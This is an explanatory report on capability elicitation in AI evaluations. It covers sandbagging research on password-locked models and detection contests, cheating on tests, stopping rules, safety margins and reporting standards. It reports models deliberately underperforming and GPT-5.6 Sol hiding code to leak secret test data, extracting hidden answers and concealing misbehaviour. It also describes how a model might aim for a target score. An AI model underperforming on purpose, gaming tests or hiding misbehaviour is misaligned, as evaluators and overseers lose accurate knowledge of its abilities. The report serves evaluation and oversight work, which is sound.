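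There is less evidence that models do this without instructions or special training. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming. Taylor and colleagues note that the scenarios in that work were crafted for the purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about it, but have little tendency to act on such reasoning.

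None of these findings establishes how often models sandbag in ordinary tests. A tester who gets an unexpectedly low score should therefore first check for a broken tool or a misread instruction.

One way to look for deliberate failure comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows none of the answers should score at about chance. A score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, chance is 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below chance.

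*Below-Chance Blindness* applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In an exploratory analysis, Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. A model that answers by position scores near chance if the right answers are evenly spread, so the test would not distinguish it from a model that doesn't know the answers. An evaluator could look for a position preference, but an honest model that is guessing may also have one. Neither method suits the bug suite, where a model that guesses will fix almost nothing and there is no chance score to fall below.

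### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning can show whether a model has an ability that it does not display. To test this method, researchers need a model that certainly has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them on two kinds of example:

prompt → answer from a weak model

password + prompt + password → answer from a strong model

The resulting password-locked model gives good answers only when the prompt contains the password. The password itself doesn't help with the task, so the difference between the scores with and without it measures the hidden ability.

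The researchers hid abilities in programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They then tried to recover these abilities without the password.

| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good solutions | Nearly all of the ability in programming, mathematics and MMLU | MMLU needed a few hundred examples, and explanations of code errors stayed well below the password score |
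| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions | More than the weaker model's own ability | The score was often far below the password score, however many examples the researchers used |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers | Most of the ability in programming and explaining code errors | Mathematics, when the locked model almost never found a correct solution |

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so most of the ability must have been there already. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each area. Fine-tuning on a subject they had never locked recovered much less.

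Reinforcement learning fell short in mathematics because it can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces. In one of the methods, the model generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If its chance of a correct answer stayed at one in a million, the chance of even one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes that people can usually get a capable model to do a task if they can check the result. The post also discusses the objection that training cannot bring out an answer the model almost never gives. Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning, but monitoring detected them and fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered their ability.

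Hofstätter and colleagues also compared elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tried worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. According to Jang and colleagues, methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best.

A password is a simple rule, and abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models that had the lock from the start of training with models that received it afterwards. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much.

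Good solutions may also be hard to obtain. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on solutions from an earlier Claude model. Their own results with weaker solutions suggest that such a test could miss some of the newer model's ability. Good solutions become even harder to obtain once a model is better at a task than anyone who could write them.

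### Detecting sandbagging

Fine-tuning can raise a score without revealing why it was low. AISI and its partners held a contest between two teams to find out whether evaluators could identify sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though some behaved oddly in ways that could arouse suspicion. The second team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

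The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring signals inside the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and suspecting all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two right, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

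One of the honest models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that the first team had disguised as a larger one. It sometimes repeated commands that had already failed, which made the second team suspicious because they expected a more capable model. Inability can therefore look like pretence when evaluators overestimate a model.

The signals inside the models worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the team did not rely on them.

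Fine-tuning on one correct solution per test was the most useful method. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The second model underperformed on only one test, and the second team ran out of time to try the method on that test, but Taylor and colleagues confirmed afterwards that it worked there. Training on other kinds of task did not help with the second model, because it underperformed only on that test. Training against refusals did not improve either sandbagging model's results. It had worked in earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', but those studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

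Honest models also improved after fine-tuning on one solution, in some cases by 10 percentage points. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because they had learned the winning game in the example, and the computer opponent always played the same way. The rise can be misleading even for a sandbagging model. One of them gained about 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from the password.

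False alarms are a bigger problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 2 models in 100 sandbag, and a test catches both but also flags 20% of the honest ones. It will flag about 22 models, and about 20 of them will be honest.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can prove it occurred. This is enough for a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, but a developer deciding how far to trust the model still needs to know why it underperformed.

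The contest's two sandbagging models were built from the same base model and trained directly to underperform. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the evaluators' methods and be harder to catch.

### Would a sandbagging model miss its target?

A model might aim for a particular score, low enough to avoid extra safeguards but high enough to look normal. In a 2025 post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, Barkan and colleagues argue that an overconfident model would score below its target, because it would deliberately fail some tasks and also fail others that it had expected to solve.

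The simplest case is a model that gives the same forecast q for every task and has a true success rate p. To reach a target score T, it makes a serious attempt at a share T/q of the tasks and fails the rest on purpose. Its average score will then be

score = (T / q) × p

The table applies this to an invented target of 40%.

| Invented case | Forecast | True success rate | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
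| Overconfident | 80% | 55% | 27.5% |
| Knows its success rate | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Can do every task | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Barkan and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this calculation with the forecasts from their experiment on short Python tasks. They set GPT-4.1's score as the target and the score of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested on those tasks, as the level that would raise an alarm. Every model scored well below the alarm level, whether the calculation assumed that the model saw all the questions in advance or one at a time. This was a simulation, so no model was sandbagging.

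The argument depends on the model being overconfident and can fail when it isn't, as the last three rows of the table show. A model that can do every task cannot be overconfident, and according to the post, van der Weij and colleagues found that such models could hit a target fairly accurately. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend including extremely difficult questions in tests.

A model could also learn about its bias from feedback or from published research in its training data. In the simulation, newer and more capable Claude models already came somewhat closer to their targets. The argument is also weaker for agents that can check their work, because an agent that runs a program's tests has less need to predict which fixes will pass.

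Even when the argument holds, the evaluator needs some idea of what the score should be. A score below that of a much weaker model is a good reason to investigate, but a broken tool could cause one too. Barkan and colleagues consider such undershooting "likely detectable" for the models they tested, but a plausible score is not evidence that a model did its best.

### Scores that are too high

A tester who reads only the failed runs will miss successes that are not genuine. In the bug suite, the model's training data might have included a published fix, the grader might accept a fix that does not work, or the agent might have altered the tests.

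If the model remembers an answer, the transcript may contain long passages that match a published solution. The agent may also write a complete solution at once for a task that normally takes several rounds of testing, or succeed while explaining the problem badly. METR does not accept a high score alone as evidence of memorisation. If there is better evidence that memorisation raised the score, METR recommends removing the task and recalculating the result. A tester can also write new bugs of similar difficulty and see whether the success rate drops.

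A programmer can look for errors in the grader by checking a random sample of the accepted fixes. If 2 out of 20 do not work, the best estimate is that 6 or 7 of the 65 accepted fixes are faulty and the true score is about 58. With such a small sample, the share of faulty fixes could easily be twice as high, so checking all 65 would be better.

Evaluators need strict rules for rejecting successes, because a developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and could dismiss successes as errors. When a model succeeds at a task, METR therefore advises changing and rerunning the task only if its code clearly departs from its description, or if a new attempt by a person shows that it is easier than the original human result suggested.

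Cheating differs from a grader's mistake because the model gets its score by breaking the rules of the task. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating. Undetected cheating is hard to rule out, and AISI notes that more capable models may try harder to hide it.

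Suppose the tester finds that the agent altered the tests in 10 of its 65 successful runs. Counting those runs as failures gives a score of 55%, counting them as successes gives 65%, and leaving them out gives 55 out of 90, or 61%. The best solution is to protect the test files and rerun the agent on those 10 bugs. If it then fixes six of them, its score is 61%.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between these methods changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR was estimating the model's time horizon in human working hours, at a 50% chance of success rather than AISI's 80%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

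METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes about those runs |
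|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone like the honest runs |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have succeeded without cheating |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This gives the most conservative of the three estimates, but it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Transformer notes that this estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

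Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes gives an estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The estimates differ much more than the bug suite's simple percentages because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, that length is greater than any in the test, and a few changed results can change it greatly.

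METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

New runs could narrow the range. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules and a repaired environment might produce more honest attempts at the long tasks. But some cheating could still go undetected. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. If a later model shows much less of this behaviour, METR says, it may have learned to avoid detection.

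## Deciding when elicitation is sufficient and reporting the result

Even without a reliable time horizon estimate, METR could compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the best existing models. The precision and elicitation a test needs depend on the claim it has to support.

### Starting from the claim

Testers need different set-ups to find out what a product does for its users, what a skilled user could get from the model, and what a well-funded attacker could get from it.

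| Claim | Set-up that can support it | In the invented bug suite |
|---|---|---|
| What a product does for its users | The product with its default model, instructions and settings | 20 bugs, if the product is a chatbot without tools |
| What a skilled user could get from the model | A good scaffold, the usual tools and a budget that such a user would pay for | 55 bugs with 2 million tokens each |
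| What a well-funded attacker could get from it | Fine-tuning, no refusals, many attempts and a very large budget | At least 65 bugs |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) also describes elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities at the level that matters for the test's purpose, which need not be the maximum. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar point about compute budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Scores at large budgets indicate what well-resourced people could achieve, and scores at small ones indicate what everyone else could.

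Showing that a model can do something takes much less work than showing that it can't. One genuine success is enough to establish an ability, but a claim of inability has to cover everything the most capable relevant user might try.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* separates two things that elicitation can be used to bound. The first is what a person could get from a model by modifying it or building a scaffold for it. The second is what the inputs a model receives after release might unlock, even if nobody is looking for dangerous behaviour. A company that hires experts to attack its model learns what attackers could get from it, but even a thorough attack may miss a behaviour that some unusual input brings out.

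### The procedure in order

The AI Security Institute's protocol asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into the development work. METR and the International Network add detail on how to divide the tasks and when to stop. Together, their advice gives this sequence:

1. Write down the claim, the measure and the planned analysis before testing the model. The International Network considers this best practice.
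2. Run a simple set-up to get a baseline.
3. Set aside the test tasks and use other tasks for development.
4. Try the set-up on a few development tasks to find faults in the tools, the grader or the connection to the model. The International Network suggests comparing these results with the developer's published scores, because a hosting company may serve a weaker version of the model.
5. Improve the set-up in rounds, using only the development tasks, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
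6. Stop when the stopping rule allows it.
7. Fix the set-up and run it on the test tasks.

Development and test tasks have to be separate because a tester who tries many set-ups will favour the lucky ones. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and the tester tries each on the same 25 bugs. If repeated runs disagree on 13% of the bugs, as in Liu and Han's experiment, chance moves each score by about

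√(0.13 / (2 × 25)) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 would then look 9 or 10 points better than it really is. A final run on new bugs removes this advantage.

The International Network calls failing to separate the tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage. If the bug suite has only 100 bugs, a final test on 25 of them would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. It would be better to collect 40 more bugs for development and keep all 100 for the test.

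METR sets a minimum standard for the elicitation set-up. The evaluator should fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and should give it room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If the model follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors, the elicitation is not good enough yet. If several versions of the model or scaffold are available, the evaluator should use the one that performs best.

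The record of the bug suite's development might look like this, with a limit of 2 million tokens per bug:

| Round (invented) | Change | Development bugs fixed, out of 40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Command line and a short prompt | 14 | – |
| 1 | Repair a tool that cut off long error messages | 18 | Keep |
| 2 | Tell the agent to run the tests before submitting | 22 | Keep |
| 3 | Shorten old tool output | 23 | Keep |
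| 4 | Add a separate planning step | 22 | Drop |
| 5 | Add a review by a second call to the model | 23 | Drop |

At the same rate of disagreement, chance would often change the result by two bugs, so the scores cannot justify any of the last three decisions. The tester keeps the change from round 3 because the transcripts show that runs no longer overflow the context window. Rounds 4 and 5 made the agent more expensive without fixing any failure that the tester could identify. Both rounds still belong in the record. The AI Security Institute asks its researchers to report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

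### When to stop

METR's stopping rule has two conditions. The evaluator must have corrected every spurious (easily fixed) failure on the development tasks, and must have dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing after the evaluator has dealt with the five most important causes, the second condition still counts as met.

In the example, rounds 1 and 2 corrected the spurious failures. If the remaining runs fail because the agent misunderstands difficult code, and neither planning nor review helps, the tester can stop. At 2 million tokens, the final set-up fixed 23 of 40 development bugs (57.5%) and 55 of 100 test bugs (55%). These rates are close, so the tester has no reason to think that the set-up suits only the development bugs. A much higher score on the development bugs would suggest that it does.

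Anyone who stops elicitation at this point should be willing to declare, as METR asks, that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The declaration requires only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain, so they can make it even if another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works.

This rule depends on the evaluators' skill, since a team with few ideas will soon run out of things to try. METR therefore suggests several checks. The most direct check of the declaration is for another team to try to beat the score. A third party can also read the failed runs and confirm that the evaluators handled them as the rule requires. The evaluators can test their whole procedure on a well-known model, to see whether it gets a reasonable score, or on a password-locked model, to see whether they recover the hidden ability. METR also warns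 that excluding or repeating runs should not lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming.

The budget can be too small even when the set-up is good. In its example protocol, METR recommends a compute budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If a programmer would charge $20 per bug and tokens cost $1 per million, the limit would be at least 40 million tokens per bug. The largest limit in the bug suite was 8 million, and the score was still rising at that point. The result therefore supports a claim about what a user could get for $8 per bug, but not about the most the model can do.

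### A margin for later improvements

A test result describes the model with the techniques of the day, and people may find better ones after its release. For a decision about safety, the tester therefore adds a margin and checks whether

measured capability + expected later gain < danger threshold

How much gain to expect from later elicitation depends on how the company releases the model. A company that hosts its model can test it again when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if necessary. If it publishes the model for download, anyone can fine-tune it for years and the company cannot take it back. METR says a decision to publish should take such fine-tuning into account.

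METR's protocol shows how a margin would work in numbers. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level about four times as long as the one below. The agent's level L is the sum of its average success rates on all the levels, and its horizon in hours is

H = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the five lowest levels and zero on the others. These add up to L = 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a later scaffold raised the fourth rate to 0.7 and the fifth to 0.4, L would rise to 3.84 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. With a hypothetical danger threshold of 3 hours, the agent would pass a test based on its measured horizon, but would fail if the test included a safety margin large enough to cover this later gain.

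There is no agreed size for the margin. METR describes its own report on the subject as a brief outline of research that could inform the choice. The best-known number is the AI Security Institute's estimate of 5 to 20 times more training compute. It goes back to a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, who converted published improvements from prompts, tools, scaffolds and similar techniques into a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and a technique raises that score to P⁺, the gain is the factor g for which

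P(g × C) = P⁺

Suppose the model tested on the bug suite fixes 20 bugs in chat, and similar models trained with 5 and 20 times as much compute would fix 38 and 55 respectively. A scaffold that raises the first model's score to 55 then has a gain of 20, because it matches the effect of 20 times as much training compute.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5 and some had one above 20, so 20 is not an upper limit. The gain also depends heavily on the task. If extra training hardly improves a score, even a small improvement from a tool counts as an enormous gain. The review relied on published results for models that are now several generations old. Some newer models already reason step by step and use tools without special prompting, so the same techniques may add less to them, while techniques that need long runs may add more.

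Newer studies mostly measure gains in other units. AISI's July 2026 results, for example, give the gain from larger token limits as a longer time horizon, which can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how the horizon grows with training compute. The estimate of 5 to 20 is therefore a good historical reason to include a margin, but it is a poorer basis for choosing the margin's size than how much elicitation has recently improved similar models on the same kind of task. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggests measuring the model's performance again later to check.

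### What a run of failures permits

Suppose that an agent makes 60 independent attempts at randomly chosen hacking exercises and fails every time. Its true success rate might still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

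If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 5%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good estimate of this limit. A single success in the 60 attempts would raise the limit to about 8%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 attempts with no successes.

A limit of 5% may offer little protection. If the true success rate were 5% on every attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

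The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of six exercises are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 60, because repeated attempts at the same exercise tend to end the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.7, the 60 attempts are worth roughly

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.7) ≈ 8

independent ones, and the limit rises to about 31%.

The result applies only to the tester's set-up, including its token limit and scaffold, and assumes that the model was trying. It also applies only to exercises like those in the sample. In a related distinction, NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent (AI 800-3). If experts picked the 60 exercises because they were convenient to grade, no formula can extend the result to attacks on real companies.

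METR's protocol allows a tester who needs a success rate below a threshold to add runs until the interval falls below it. The protocol requires a correction for this, because every additional look at the results is another chance to stop on a lucky result. If the interval still includes the threshold and the tester does not want to continue, METR says to treat the model as above the threshold.

### Official requirements and company reports

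The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Code's lead drafters assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

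Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign the Code promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model underperforms, deliberately or not. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the scaffolds and tools people are likely to use with the model. These two minimums cover the claims about attackers and skilled users.

Appendix 3.4 covers the resources needed for this. Testers should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one. They also need enough compute for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. It also calls for qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched early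 and found none.

The Code's elicitation clause contains no stopping rule. Its "state of the art" standard rises as techniques improve, which suits a fast-changing field, but people can disagree about whether a particular test met it. METR's rule is more specific but has no legal force.

American guidance is voluntary too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft meant to make automated benchmark tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. The International Network builds on this draft and adds advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. Its advice is most useful for question-and-answer tests because it leaves agent tests out of its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

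Company reports are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the elicitation that eight developers reported for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside the text of Appendix 3.2. Reported measures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and best-of-five scoring in weapons-related tests. Such a list shows which techniques a company used, but readers also need to know how much each one raised the score and why the company stopped. Transparency in general may be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

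### Cost, comparison and ordinary use

Thorough elicitation is expensive. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. That budget is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but far more than most university groups can afford. The International Network says it is still unclear whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

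Evaluators can avoid much of the cost, however, because only claims that a model cannot do something need maximal elicitation. If a model passes a danger threshold with a simple scaffold, and the successes are genuine, a better scaffold cannot change the conclusion. The Code of Practice also lets companies run lighter tests during development and keep the full procedure for decisions such as a release. A university group without a large budget can still publish a sound result if it limits its claim to the set-up it tested.

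Elicitation also makes models harder to compare. If a tester spends a month improving the scaffold for one model and a day on another, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects the difference in effort. NIST therefore advises evaluators to standardise what agents may use in each benchmark. But a shared set-up can favour one model by accident, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that comparable conditions do not guarantee full elicitation.

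According to the International Network, testers should always grade all models in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If they want to know both how models compare in the same setup and how well each performs in a setup tuned for it, they can report two scores. Suppose that model A fixes 55 bugs and model B fixes 50 in a shared scaffold, but after a tester spends a week tuning the setup for each model, A fixes 60 and B fixes 72. A buyer who will use the shared scaffold should prefer A, while someone worried about what a determined user could do should pay more attention to B.

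Another objection is that no ordinary user works like an elicitation team. In comments on the NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as a test objective and ask NIST to give reliability equal standing. An agent that fixes 65 bugs after weeks of preparation may disappoint a customer who installs it and types a one-line request. This is a good argument against using a maximum score to predict everyday results, but not against using one to judge risk, since an attacker has every reason to prepare carefully. A report that gives both the default score and the best one is useful for both purposes.

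### A report on the bug suite

A report on the invented suite could fit into one table.

| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this scaffold and up to 8 million tokens per bug, the model fixes about two-thirds of bugs like these |
| Model and access | The exact version name, used through the developer's API |
| Dates | 3 to 14 August 2026 |
| Reason for this model | The strongest in its family on the first day of the test |
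| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, default randomness, one run per bug |
| Tasks | 100 bugs drawn at random from one company's records, and 40 others for development |
| Scaffold | Command line, the program's tests and shortening of old output; no web access |
| Elicitation | Five rounds on the development bugs, with a record of each; no fine-tuning |
| Results | 20 bugs in chat, 55 at 2 million tokens and 65 at 8 million (95% interval: 56% to 74%) |
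| Model's own forecast | 80 bugs |
| Effect of the budget | Five more bugs between 4 and 8 million tokens, so the score was still rising |
| Failures | All 35 runs used up their tokens; 9 were still making progress and 26 were repeating failed ideas |
| Successes | A programmer checked all 65 fixes and found no cheating |
| Comparison | None; no programmer attempted the same bugs |
| Not tested | Larger budgets, fine-tuning, other companies' software |

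A manager can use this report to plan for about 65 repairs, or 55 if the company can afford only the smaller budget. The model may be able to fix some of the other 35 bugs, since nine of the failed runs were still making progress when they stopped.

### What to look for in a published result

To make such details routine, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI. They wrote it for the most common kind of study, in which researchers test an existing model on a practical task, because guidelines for clinical trials and prediction models do not cover it. A reader can use its main items as questions:

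- Which exact version of the model did the researchers test, and how did they reach it?
- When did they test it?
- Did the developer offer a stronger model in the same family, and why did the researchers choose this one?
- Is the claim about the best AI available, about what people actually use, or about this class of model?
- What did they compare the model with?
- Was reasoning on or off?
- Which sampling settings did they use, and how much did the output vary?

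Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it leaves out the version, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. Reporting these items would add about two sentences to a typical paper. A separate specification of the checklist names the version and the test date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Readers can look for all four items. For papers with a DOI, their FrontierLag website estimates how far the tested model was behind the best one.

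The checklist covers only what researchers disclosed, so a paper could answer every question even if the researchers tested the model badly. For a claim that a model cannot do something, the reader should also check whether anyone read the failed runs, whether the score was still rising at the largest budget, and whether the researchers tried to improve the set-up before they gave up. If a paper doesn't address any of these, its result supports a claim only about that set-up.
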